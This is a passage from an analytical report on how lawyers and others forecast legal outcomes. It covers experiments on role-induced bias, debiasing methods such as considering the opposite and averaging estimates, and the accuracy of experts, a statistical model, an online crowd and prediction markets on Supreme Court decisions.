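In the first semester, students knew their roles for five days and had a much longer text to read, but the two sides disagreed no more than they did among students who had known their roles for 40 minutes. According to *Attorneys Beware* (Baratz, 2013), Eigen and Listokin also found that students who spent more time on the case were no more biased. Both findings suggest that the bias arises early and then stays about the same. However, neither comparison was randomised, and the interval for the first semester is very wide.

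Men and women did not differ detectably, and they were about equally certain of their predictions (72.5% and 70.6% on average). Eigen and Listokin found no difference either. These results make it less likely that the women among the 481 litigators did better because they were more resistant to role-induced bias, though both studies could have missed a gap of several points.

In the last two semesters, a random half of the students saw an extra message, meant to remove the bias, before they made their prediction. They read that they had been advocates during the argument, and that the question now called for their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer". The two sides still disagreed by 26 points.

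Spamann concludes that the reminder did not meaningfully help, but the experiment was too small to provide more than weak evidence for this. Only 51 of the students who saw the message had argued for a side. A rough calculation from the figures in the table suggests that the reminder could have had any effect from narrowing the gap by 34 points, which would have eliminated the bias, to widening it by 24 points.

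The message may have had another effect, making students more likely to predict that the petitioner would win. In the two semesters when it appeared, 42% of the students who saw it made that prediction, compared with 24% of those who did not. Spamann guesses that the word "neutral" moved students towards even odds. But students who saw the message were just as certain of their predictions as the others, which is surprising if they had come to see the case as evenly balanced.

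A 30-point gap in yes-or-no predictions can also come from a smaller gap in probabilities. Someone who puts the petitioner's chances at 49% predicts a loss, but at 51% would predict a win. The students were about 71.5% certain of their predictions on average. If that average held for both sides, and for predicted wins and losses alike, the petitioner's advocates gave the petitioner a 50% chance on average and the respondent's advocates gave it 37%, a gap of about 13 points. Divided equally, that is six or seven points per side, close to the seven points by which the 481 litigators overestimated their chances. The match may be a coincidence, but it means that role-induced bias could be large enough to account for the litigators' average error without selection.

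The average may also hide large differences between people. Spamann notes that a 30-point gap would appear if 70% of the students were unbiased and the rest always sided with their client. Stark and Milyavsky found some evidence of such differences. They gave their students a questionnaire on the need for closure, a preference for firm answers over ambiguity. Students who scored higher were more partisan in valuing the case.

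### Why the two sides disagree

Perhaps the simplest explanation is wishful thinking. Advocates want to win, so they persuade themselves that they will. If wishful thinking were the only cause, the bias should shrink once they leave the role and can gain only by being accurate.

Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested this on 149 students in Bonn. The case was about an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. Six pieces of evidence pointed to guilt, including an eyewitness, and six pointed the other way. The strongest of these was that someone had seen the employee shortly after the theft in a place that was hard to reach in the time. The researchers randomly made each student an intern for the prosecution or the defence and gave them 20 minutes to outline their side's argument. The students then had to predict how a real German court had decided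 the case, and a correct answer earned them €5. (Three of the four judges whom the researchers had consulted would have convicted.)

By this point the students had finished their work as interns and could only lose by being partisan. Yet the prosecution's interns predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than the defence's, and on average they put the probability of guilt 16 points higher. Stark and Milyavsky report that the bias persisted in a second experiment, where the reward was €100. It also appeared in a third, where the students made their predictions to prepare for plea bargaining and a mistake would hurt their own side.

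Engel and Glöckner favour a different explanation, that people make sense of complicated evidence by building a coherent story. Once one story has an advantage, people give more weight to the evidence that fits it and less to the evidence that doesn't, and they interpret new evidence in light of that story. An advocate's role gives one story this advantage from the start, and the advocate doesn't notice weighing the evidence differently as a result.

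They measured these changes directly. Before hearing about the theft, the students rated similar evidence in everyday settings, such as how far to trust a bystander who is 95% sure they saw a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. After making their predictions, the students rated the evidence in the theft case. Their ratings had shifted in favor of the side they had worked for, mainly because they now gave less weight to the evidence against it.

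The third possibility is that advocates look for or remember mainly the arguments on their own side. In the 1993 experiment, each side recalled more of the arguments in its own favour. But selective memory could be a result of the bias as well as a cause, since people tend to remember what they consider important. Engel and Glöckner also made everyone read all twelve pieces of evidence before drafting an argument, so their students' bias can't have come merely from not seeing the other side's case.

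The evidence best supports the view that taking a side changes how people weigh arguments. This fits the 1995 experiment, in which it mattered whether people learned their role before or after reading the case. Hippel and Hoeppner found that self-serving weighing of arguments accounted for the whole effect of that order on settlements. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also blame selective evaluation of information.

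Wishful thinking may still start the process. Engel and Glöckner cite experiments by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which students acted for either a university or a student accused of cheating, and investigated the case. The investigators came to want their side to win, and those who wanted it most were the most biased. If wanting to win affects how people read the evidence, offering them money for accuracy afterwards may be too late to undo the effect. The failure of the €100 reward is therefore good evidence that the students offered it were not just putting on a show of loyalty, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking.

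### Disagreement and calibration

All these experiments used students, few of whom had ever advised a client. Practising lawyers have more experience but also have fees and reputations at stake, so their bias could be smaller or larger. Spamann's students argued the case before making a prediction, whereas lawyers usually have to advise a client long before any hearing. But lawyers seldom study a case before they know which side they are on, and in the motorcycle experiments, participants who studied the case before learning their side were less biased.

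Each experiment also used a single case, except the moot courts, which used a few closely balanced ones. Advocates would presumably disagree less about a lopsided case, which leaves less room for interpretation than an ambiguous one. The experiments can show that being assigned a side biases predictions, but the size of the gap in one case is a poor guide to its size in another.

The most important limit is that a gap between two sides' predictions doesn't measure calibration. Calibration depends on outcomes, and *Newman* had none because the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The motorcycle case had only one award, and another judge might have awarded twice as much or nothing.

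Without outcomes, we can't tell how the error is divided between the sides. On average, the petitioner's advocates put the petitioner's chances at 50%, and the other side put them at 37%. If the true chance was 50%, the petitioner's advocates were right on average and all the bias was on the other side. If it was 37%, the reverse is true. If it was 70%, both sides were too pessimistic about the petitioner, and the bias from their role brought the petitioner's advocates closer to the truth. The students who played justices are not a reliable benchmark, because their estimate of 40% is statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint between the two sides, and even neutral observers can be wrong about how a court will rule.

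## Experiments on methods for reducing forecasting bias

The best-known remedy for an overconfident forecast is to "consider the opposite" by listing reasons the prediction may be wrong before putting a number on it. In experiments with students, this has brought the predictions of the two sides in a lawsuit much closer together. When litigators tried it on their own cases, it did not change their confidence. Averaging two people's estimates improves accuracy more reliably, though lawyers tend to resist it.

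### Reasons against one's own answer

In early studies of general knowledge, people who said they were 90% sure of an answer were right only about 75% of the time, and those who said they were certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people who lean towards an answer think mostly of reasons in its favour. If so, having them write down reasons against it should make their confidence more realistic.

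In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was right. They answered one set of ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason, which took about three minutes per question. Calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers that people gave a probability of 90% or more.

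A second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, tested which kinds of reasons improved calibration. After 30 ordinary questions, the volunteers answered 30 more, this time writing down reasons between choosing an answer and giving a probability. One group wrote the best reason for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only writing the reason against significantly improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people already think of those without prompting. People who wrote one of each improved slightly, but their objections often did little more than qualify the supporting reason.

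Some volunteers found it surprisingly hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people who had to give only a contradicting reason, 11 wrote mostly or entirely supporting ones. (The researchers left them out of the main analysis, but including them did not change the conclusion.)

The gains were also small in absolute terms. The miscalibration term of the Brier score averaged about 0.015 across the three groups on the ordinary questions and about 0.011 on the later ones. Even perfect calibration would have improved the volunteers' Brier scores by only about 0.015. The 481 litigators had a little more to gain, but their main problem was poor discrimination.

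Later research has been mostly favourable. *Known Unknowns* (2015) describes prompting people to consider the alternative and appointing a devil's advocate in a group as successful ways to improve calibration. But Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which arguments against the chosen answer did not improve calibration, and another in which people who imagined pessimistic scenarios were no less optimistic about when they would finish a task.

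One question about the other side's arguments may be enough to reduce the bias that comes from reading only one side of a lawsuit. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 149 students the background to two civil cases and the arguments of only one side in each. The students had to predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, voted for the plaintiff. Although they knew they had seen only half of the arguments, those who read the plaintiff's side predicted 7.1 more votes for the plaintiff than those who read the defendant's. The difference was only 2.7 votes among other students, who first rated whether the arguments they had not seen would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had. On average, these students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to have come from not thinking about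 the other side's case rather than from a low opinion of it.

Reducing a bias does not always make forecasts more accurate. In another experiment by Brenner and colleagues, some people read one side's arguments and others read both. People who read only the plaintiff's arguments mispredicted the jury's vote by 22 percentage points on average. The average error was 18 points both for people who read only the defendant's arguments and for people who read both sides. Even those who read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's support by 9 points. Reading only the defendant's arguments pushed predictions the other way, which happened to cancel out this error.

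### Listing the weaknesses of a case

Babcock and colleagues applied the method to negotiation in 1997, using the motorcycle case. They split 98 business students into 49 pairs, each with a plaintiff and a defendant, and gave each pair 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and the results counted towards the students' grades. Before predicting the judge's award, students in about half of the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. These students also had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

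| | No prompt (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of five-minute periods to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between the sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but the experiment was small. Nine pairs failed to settle in one group and one pair in the other. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the gap runs from about $3,000 to about $31,000.

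A smaller gap doesn't mean the predictions were more accurate. Both sides could have moved towards the award of $30,560, or plaintiffs could have stayed at $50,000 while defendants went up to $45,000. Babcock and colleagues published only the gap, not the average prediction on each side, so we can't tell which is closer to what happened. The award is also a weak benchmark. Stark and Milyavsky disclose that no judge had decided the case and that the figure was a valuation by an expert with litigation experience.

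The prompt may not have brought the members of each pair closer to agreement. The published standard errors imply that their estimates typically differed by about $29,000 (root mean square) in both groups. Without the prompt, the plaintiff nearly always expected a larger award than the defendant did. With it, the defendant expected the larger award about as often as the plaintiff, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average. This change in direction still helps negotiations, because a defendant who expects to lose more than the plaintiff expects to win will be glad to settle.

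According to Stark and Milyavsky, the prompt not only asked for weaknesses but also included the information that plaintiffs' predictions were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', that pairs who were far apart were more likely to end up in court and pay legal expenses, and in which direction each side would probably be wrong. A student could have used this information to adjust a prediction, or to bargain more flexibly, without reconsidering the evidence. Among the pairs who read the prompt, those with widely different predictions took no longer to settle than the others, which suggests that the prompt also influenced the bargaining in some way other than by changing predictions.

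Telling people about the bias is probably not enough to reduce it. In earlier research by some of the same authors, students who learned about the bias were just as biased and no more likely to settle. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Instructions to be fair have also worked poorly. Stark and Milyavsky cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which telling people to consider the opposite helped, but telling them to weigh the evidence impartially did not. Spamann's reminder to think like a neutral observer had no clear effect either.

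Stark and Milyavsky repeated the test with their 468 law students, but removed one sentence of the prompt that they thought was too suggestive. In this table, a positive gap means that the plaintiff's lawyers gave the higher figure. The numbers in brackets are the gap in standard deviations, which measure how much individual students' answers varied.

| Gap between the two sides | No prompt (232 students) | Listed weaknesses (236 students) |
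|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 (0.24) | −$3,065 (−0.09) |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 (0.49) | $15,684 (0.54) |

The bias in predictions disappeared, but the students disagreed about fairness as much as before. Stark and Milyavsky suggest that considering the opposite helps with factual questions, and that imagining how the dispute looks to the opponent might work better for views about fairness. Students with a strong need for closure, who were the most partisan, were no more resistant to the prompt than the others.

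The evidence that the prompt improved predictions is weaker than it looks in the table, because there was not much bias to remove. The gap changed by about $11,000, with a margin of error of about $12,000, so the change could be due to chance. Stark and Milyavsky also excluded seven students who ignored the instruction to list weaknesses. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether listing weaknesses works, but it makes the prompt look slightly more effective than it would be in practice.

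This experiment allows a rough check on accuracy. The "award" in this version was $45,840. Without the prompt, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted $51,500 on average and the defendant's lawyers predicted $43,300. With the prompt, the averages were roughly $46,500 and $49,500. So the plaintiff's lawyers moved closer to the award, while the defendant's lawyers went from about $2,500 too low to more than $3,500 too high.

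Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, tested other remedies for this bias on 166 people acting as legal advisers. Advisers to the claimant predicted awards 69% higher than advisers to the defendant, a much larger gap than the 19% among Stark and Milyavsky's students who received no prompt. Both sides also found the arguments for their own side 30% more convincing than those against it.

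Jeklic used three methods to reduce advisers' bias: warning them about it, having them consider the opponent's perspective, and "dialectical bootstrapping", which asks people to assume their first estimate was wrong, make a second one, and average the two. These methods reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Many of the advisers believed they saw the case objectively and that bias was a problem for other people. Advisers who were more in the habit of questioning their first intuitions were somewhat less biased.

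### Litigators and their own cases

In their study of 481 litigators, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues ran a randomised test of whether thinking of reasons for failure makes lawyers less confident. They asked 212 of the lawyers for reasons why they might not reach their goals before asking for a probability of success. The other 269 either gave reasons afterwards or were not asked for any. Both groups put their chances of success at 64.3% on average.

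This is fairly strong evidence that listing reasons first does not greatly reduce overconfidence. The lawyers were overconfident by about seven percentage points on average, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about four points at the 95% level. Among lawyers who gave themselves more than a 60% chance, those who had listed reasons first gave an average estimate of 75.7%, compared with 76.6% for the rest, and both groups were clearly overconfident.

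The one apparent success was among lawyers who put their chances below 45%. Those who had listed reasons were well calibrated, while the others were much too pessimistic. But the two groups' forecasts were almost the same, averaging 28% and 26%. Their calibration differed mainly because their cases turned out differently, and listing reasons on a questionnaire is unlikely to have affected the outcomes. With only 27 lawyers in one group and 38 in the other, the difference was probably luck.

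To explain why a method that worked on students failed with litigators, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers are more invested in real cases than students are in simulated ones. That may be part of the reason, but the method can still work when personal stakes are high. Stark and Milyavsky cite a 1985 study by Hoch in which it reduced business students' overconfidence about how many job offers they would receive and when.

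Professional identity could matter more than the stakes. Lawyers who are used to projecting confidence might list a weakness without letting it affect their forecast. The lawyers' answers slightly support this. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues classified the first reason each lawyer gave, 37.5% concerned the facts of the case and 24.8% the judge or jury. Only 3.2% concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side. Eighteen of the lawyers asked for reasons declined to give any. However, the facts and the jury may be the main risks in most cases.

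The treatment was also weaker than the one in the negotiation experiment. The lawyers received no warning about how biased people in their position tend to be, and many gave only one reason. Most of them filled in a written questionnaire at training seminars, where the researchers could not control the order in which they answered, so some may have written down a probability before they thought about how they could fail. However, one contradicting reason was enough to improve calibration in the general-knowledge experiment.

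Familiarity with the case may be a better explanation. Koriat and colleagues thought their method worked by drawing attention to evidence people had neglected. Students who have just read a file may well have missed many of its problems. A litigator preparing for trial has probably spent months thinking about the case's weaknesses, so writing them down adds little. An overconfident litigator is more likely to be underweighting those weaknesses than overlooking them.

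The experiments also measured different things. In the negotiation experiment, the main measure of bias was the dollar gap between the two sides' predictions, while Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues compared average confidence. The choice of measure matters because, in the second experiment by Koriat and colleagues, the contradicting reason improved calibration but barely changed the average probability. But the difference in measures can't fully explain the failure, because the litigators' calibration was also much the same whether or not they had listed reasons.

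An experiment that gave litigators the stronger prompt about their own cases would help distinguish between these explanations. For now, students' results are a poor guide to how well the method works for experienced people forecasting the success of their own work.

### Second opinions

Completely removing role-induced bias might not make individual forecasts much more accurate. Among Stark and Milyavsky's students who received no prompt, predictions on the same side had a standard deviation of about $34,500, while role shifted each side's average by only about $4,000. Removing that shift would have reduced the typical student's error by less than 1%, because nearly all of the error came from disagreement among students with the same role and file.

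Averaging helps with this larger problem. Suppose a jury will award $100,000, and two lawyers predict $60,000 and $180,000. They are off by $40,000 and $80,000, but their average of $120,000 is off by only $20,000. If both had guessed too low, say $40,000 and $60,000, the average would be off by $50,000, the same as the lawyers' average error. So a lawyer who doesn't know which of two estimates is better can expect to gain from averaging them whenever the truth might lie in between. If the errors are independent and similar in size, averaging two estimates reduces the typical random error by 29%.

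In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues (2011) tested how lawyers use a second opinion. Pairs of experienced trial lawyers and pairs of law students estimated the verdicts in real cases. Mathie (2016), in *A second opinion can be helpful … or not*, a summary for practising lawyers, reports that the study used six California cases with verdicts from $35,000 to $4.25 million. The lawyers all represented plaintiffs in personal injury cases.

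The participants estimated each verdict four times. They made the first estimate alone, then saw their partner's and could revise their own. Next they had to agree on a joint estimate, and finally each made another individual estimate.

Working alone, the lawyers were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. For a verdict of $100,000, that means a guess of $41,000 or $244,000. The students were wrong by a factor of nearly 7, so experience helped here, unlike in the studies of calibration. The lawyers guessed too low 63% of the time. Plaintiffs' lawyers would be expected to guess too high if they were optimistic about every case, but these lawyers had no clients in the cases they were judging.

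Seeing a partner's estimate reduced the lawyers' typical error to a factor of about 2.1. Averaging the two estimates would have reduced it further, but the lawyers did this only 5.5% of the time, and in 53% of cases they ignored their partner's estimate. On average they moved 20% of the way towards it, for example from $100,000 to $120,000 if the partner had said $200,000. Students moved about a third of the way. According to Mathie, the lawyers were better than the students at telling which estimates deserved attention, but not good enough at it to do better than averaging.

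Making the partners agree on a number solved much of this problem. The lawyers' joint estimates were about as accurate as a simple average would have been, and most of the improvement remained when they went back to giving individual estimates. Jacobson and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would keep improving as groups got larger, but that the first additional estimate would help the most. The average of all the students' estimates was more accurate than the estimates of a typical lawyer working alone.

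These were estimates of money, not probabilities, so the experiment did not measure calibration. But the principle also applies to probabilities. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) state in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* that the average of several people's probability estimates is generally better than the individual estimates.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If two lawyers on the same side are both too optimistic, their average will be too. Mathie therefore advises against asking a partner with a similar practice, and against revealing one's own estimate first, because the other person may anchor on it. He points out that the opponent's figure in a mediation is especially useful because it will probably be on the other side of the eventual verdict.

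The results also show a problem with the case reviews that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend. They warn that lawyers may discount an assessment that conflicts with what they want to believe. The lawyers in Jacobson's experiment had no stake in the cases and still ignored about half of the second opinions. A firm would probably do better to record both estimates and average them than to let the lawyer in charge of the case decide how much weight to give the reviewer's.

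### Training and scored practice

Regular feedback can correct miscalibration, at least on the kind of question that people practise. Koriat and colleagues describe a programme by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they were. Their calibration improved, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. People seem to have learned a simple adjustment, such as saying 75% when they felt like saying 90%. But the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, even when the format was the same.

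A litigator with ten trials a year would need 20 years to collect as many results to learn from as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers had in a single session. A firm could pool its lawyers' forecasts, but that would show the average error rather than each lawyer's own.

Results are more encouraging in forecasting tournaments, where volunteers predict world events and receive scores. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that training in probability and working in teams each improved both calibration and discrimination. The training included starting from base rates and averaging several estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed four years of these tournaments and found that practice helped, and that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no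 training.

A 10% improvement would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is useful but not dramatic. The questions covered many subjects, so the volunteers evidently learned something more general than how to adjust their confidence on one type of question. The training combined several lessons, and it is unclear which mattered. The volunteers also had no clients, so we can't tell from the tournaments whether training reduces bias in people who have taken a side.

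Mediation may be the closest thing to such training in legal practice. Frenkel and Stark looked at personal injury cases in the Californian settlement data. Defendants made decision errors in 26.3% of cases overall, but in only 16.8% when their lawyers were also mediators. These lawyers had all had at least 30 hours of mediation training. The training may not be the cause of the lower error rate, or of the similar figures for plaintiffs. Frenkel and Stark, who both teach mediation, admit that they may have confirmation bias.

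The experiments measured such different outcomes that their effects can't be ranked by size:

| Method | Study | Sample | Outcome measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a reason against one's answer | Koriat and colleagues | 66 volunteers, 11 of them excluded | Calibration on general-knowledge questions | Significant improvement |
| Rating the strength of the unseen side | Brenner and colleagues | 149 students | Gap in predicted votes, out of 20 | 7.1 without, 2.7 with |
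| Listing weaknesses, with information about the bias | Babcock and colleagues | 98 business students | Gap in predicted award; failure to settle | $21,783 without, $4,676 with; 35% without, 4% with |
| Listing weaknesses, with slightly less information | Stark and Milyavsky | 468 law students | Gap in predicted award; gap in fair settlement | $8,172 without, −$3,065 with; $16,351 without, $15,684 with |
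| Listing reasons for possible failure | Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues | 481 litigators | Average confidence in own case | 64.3% with and without |
| Warning, opponent's perspective, averaging with a second estimate of one's own | Jeklic | 166 legal advisers | Gap in predicted award | Smaller, but not eliminated |
| Seeing a partner's estimate | Jacobson and colleagues | Pairs of experienced trial lawyers | Typical error in predicted verdict | Factor of 2.5 before, 2.1 after |
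| Training in probability, under an hour | Chang and colleagues | Tournament volunteers | Brier score | 6% to 11% better than without |

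## Experts, crowds and betting markets on Supreme Court decisions

The best-known test of Supreme Court forecasting gives little support to the idea that lawyers predict badly mainly because they take a side. People who predict the Court's rulings for research, fun or profit usually have no client in the case, so they should do much better if that idea were right. But in the term that began in October 2002, legal experts got 59% of outcomes right, compared with 75% for a simple statistical model and 72% for predicting a reversal every time. An online crowd has since done better, though it had more information than the experts.

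### Eighty-three experts against a formula

Two political scientists and two law professors ran the test, and *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger and colleagues, 2004) reports the main results. For every case of the term, the team collected predictions before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question each side's lawyers.

*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), a shorter account by the same team, describes the 83 experts. They were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each predicted cases in their own speciality. The researchers sent them the lower court's opinion and references to the parties' briefs, and they could consult any other source. For each case, they had to choose "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court as a whole and for each justice,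 without conferring. The team promised to keep individual predictions secret, so nobody risked public embarrassment. The plan was to have three experts for each case, but the final analysis had 171 predictions on 68 cases.

The model used only six facts about each case:

- which regional appeals court it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner (the party appealing), such as an employer or an injured person
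- the type of respondent
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers chose the facts on this list because they were available before argument and might plausibly be related to the result, not because of any particular theory. They then built classification trees from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. These trees work like flow charts, in which each answer about a case leads either to another question or to a prediction.

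The first of the eleven trees predicted whether the Court would reach a unanimous liberal decision, and the second whether it would reach a unanimous conservative one. If exactly one of them predicted unanimity, that was the forecast. Otherwise, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority determined the forecast. Some of these nine trees also used the predicted votes of other justices.

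The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, predicted that she would vote to reverse any liberal ruling in a divided case. That term the Court heard two challenges to the use of race in university admissions, one about a law school (*Grutter v. Bollinger*) and one about undergraduates (*Gratz v. Bollinger*). The cases matched on all six features the model used, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She did so in *Gratz*, but in *Grutter* she wrote the opinion upholding the law school's policy. A specialist could have compared the two policies, but the model had no information about them.

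| Forecaster, 2002 term | Justices' votes correct | Case outcomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Individual experts | 67.9% | 59.1% |
| Always "reverse" | – | 72.1% |

The experts could match the model on votes and still do much worse on outcomes because a forecaster who gets eight of the nine votes right in a 5–4 case can get the outcome wrong if the ninth vote was decisive. The experts were good at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose votes seldom decide a close case. They did worst on O'Connor. The model was significantly better than the experts on O'Connor and on Justices Kennedy and Rehnquist, whose votes were also important for building a majority.

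The experts did better than the model in eight cases about judicial power, which mostly raised narrow questions of court procedure. One of these, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, was about whether a statute's wording stopped a defendant from moving a case from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, whereas the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues suggest that such cases depend on the text of a statute or on precedent, which experts can read but the model did not use. The model did particularly well in cases about economic activity. These comparisons rest on very few cases, though, and reclassifying one or two could change them.

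The model's 75% accuracy appears to include forecasts that were corrected after the results were known. In July 2003, after the term had ended, Washington University (2003) disclosed a programming error that had fed some cases into the model incorrectly, for example by recording the wrong appeals court. Fixing it changed 13 of the published forecasts, seven from "affirm" to "reverse" and six the other way. The correction did not change the model's decision trees, so the corrected forecasts are still a reasonable test of the model.

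### Always predicting reversal

As in the 2024 term, always predicting "reverse" would have worked well in the 2002 term. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Granted & Noted List* (2003) gives the result of every case that term. The Court reversed or vacated (cancelled) the lower court's decision at least in part in 49 of the study's 68 cases, or 72%. The model got 51 right. An advantage of two cases could easily be luck, so the study is weak evidence that the six features predict anything beyond the base rate.

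The experts finished 13 percentage points behind the rule of always predicting "reverse", which is much stronger evidence that they neglected the base rate. Each time they predicted "affirm", they gained a case on the rule if the Court affirmed and lost one if it reversed. Since they finished behind, their "affirm" predictions must have been wrong more often than right. They would have done better to ignore their reasons for expecting the Court to affirm.

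Nobody could have known in October 2002 that the rate for that term would be 72%, but the general tendency was already known. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, report that the petitioner has won 68% of cases since 2000. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* puts the average reversal rate since 2007 at 71%.

Martin and colleagues offer legal training as an explanation. Lawyers learn to concentrate on a few leading cases and reason from them, while the model gave equal weight to all 628. No expert could remember that many results, let alone weigh them equally. In a survey after they made their predictions, large majorities of the experts dismissed three of the model's six features as unimportant: the court the case came from and the identities of the two parties. But about two thirds of their responses rated the justices'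 policy preferences as important.

The German tax professionals who did no better than laypeople also had no client to please. The two studies suggest that removing an advocate's bias doesn't make a specialist a good forecaster. Neither study can show whether the specialists were overconfident, because yes-or-no predictions don't include probabilities.

### Letting the experts vote

Taking a majority vote of the experts helped somewhat. In seven cases there were only two experts and they disagreed. In the other 61, the majority was right 40 times, or 66%. Individual experts were right 60% of the time in those 61 cases, compared with 59% in all cases, so voting added about six points.

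That is roughly what probability theory predicts. If three experts each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With nine such experts, the chance that a majority is right is about 73%. But voting makes errors more likely in misleading cases. If each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right about 35% of the time. Experts who have read the same briefs and learned from the same precedents are also likely to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would probably help less than it would if their errors were independent.

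The evidence that the model beat the experts is also weaker when the experts' predictions are combined by majority vote. If each expert's prediction is treated as independent, the model's lead over individual experts is statistically significant (p = 0.025). If ties count as errors, the majority was right 59% of the time, and the p-value for its difference from the model rises to 0.07. Martin and colleagues also estimated how the tied cases would have come out with a third expert. Using those estimates, the majority was right 65% of the time, and the difference from the model could well be due to chance (p = 0.26). Even with the ties resolved this way, the majority was less accurate than always predicting reversal.

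### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league in which anyone can score points by correctly predicting the Court's decisions and the justices' votes. In the first season, players made over 11,000 predictions on 81 cases. The most active players got almost 65% of the cases right, which is better than the experts of 2002 but below the Court's usual reversal rate.

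Later results were better. Blackman, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito studied ways of combining the players' predictions and reported a peak accuracy of over 80%. Some of that peak is probably luck, because it comes from the best of many methods tried on past cases. Luck probably also helped the best individual players, who got up to 85% of cases right, according to Blackman's post *Justice Alito* on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. If 1,000 players each had a 72% chance of being right on each of 70 cases, independently of one another, about five of them would reach 85% by luck.

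The crowd's ordinary performance is more informative. Stiglitz reports that in October Term 2024 the crowd correctly predicted 80% of the justices' votes and 76% of case outcomes, both far above the 2002 experts' figures. But always predicting "reverse" would have been right in 73% of cases that term by Stiglitz's count, and in 75% by Ballotpedia's. With about 60 cases, the crowd's advantage over this rule was one or two cases, similar to the model's advantage in 2002.

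The crowd and the experts worked under very different conditions, so the crowd's higher accuracy doesn't show that amateurs forecast better than professors. The experts had to predict before oral argument. FantasySCOTUS players can change their predictions until the Court releases its decision, so they can listen to the justices' questions and read months of commentary on them.

Data from oral argument seems to improve predictions a lot. Kaufman and colleagues tested their statistical method on cases from 2005 to 2015. It was right 61% of the time with only the basic facts of each case, 73% with only data from the argument, and 74% with both. None of the methods they compared beat the rule of always predicting a win for the petitioner unless it used data from the argument. This is another reason to suspect that the 2002 model, which had no such data, was lucky to beat the rule.

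Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium* reports that Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for *The New York Times*, predicted 12 of 16 cases correctly in the 2002 term. Her 75% accuracy equals the model's and suggests she may have been a better forecaster than the experts, but 16 cases are too few to settle it. Someone with the experts' accuracy would do at least as well about 15% of the time.

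Blackman thinks the Court has become more predictable, with fewer votes in doubt in most cases, and he gives this as one reason that interest in the league has faded. He writes that people who follow the Court now care less about whether it will affirm or reverse and more about how it will rule. The reasoning in an opinion can matter to thousands of people who have no interest in the parties, and an accuracy score doesn't measure whether anyone foresaw that reasoning.

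FantasySCOTUS also displays the crowd's current prediction for each case, so players can copy one another. A thousand predictions from people who have seen the crowd's prediction may contain no more information than a much smaller number of independent ones.

A vote share isn't a probability either. If 90% of players predict a reversal, the chance of a reversal could be 90%, but it could also be 55%, if nearly everyone thinks the case is close and leans slightly the same way. To turn vote shares into calibrated probabilities, someone would have to check how often the Court reversed when about 90% of players expected it to.

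### The market on Trump's tariffs

Prediction markets produce a probability directly. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance can buy at 40 cents and expect to make 10 cents on average. Such purchases push up the price until buyers and sellers balance, so the price serves as the market's forecast. Unlike a vote, a market gives more weight to people who are confident enough to bet more, and penalises them if they are wrong.

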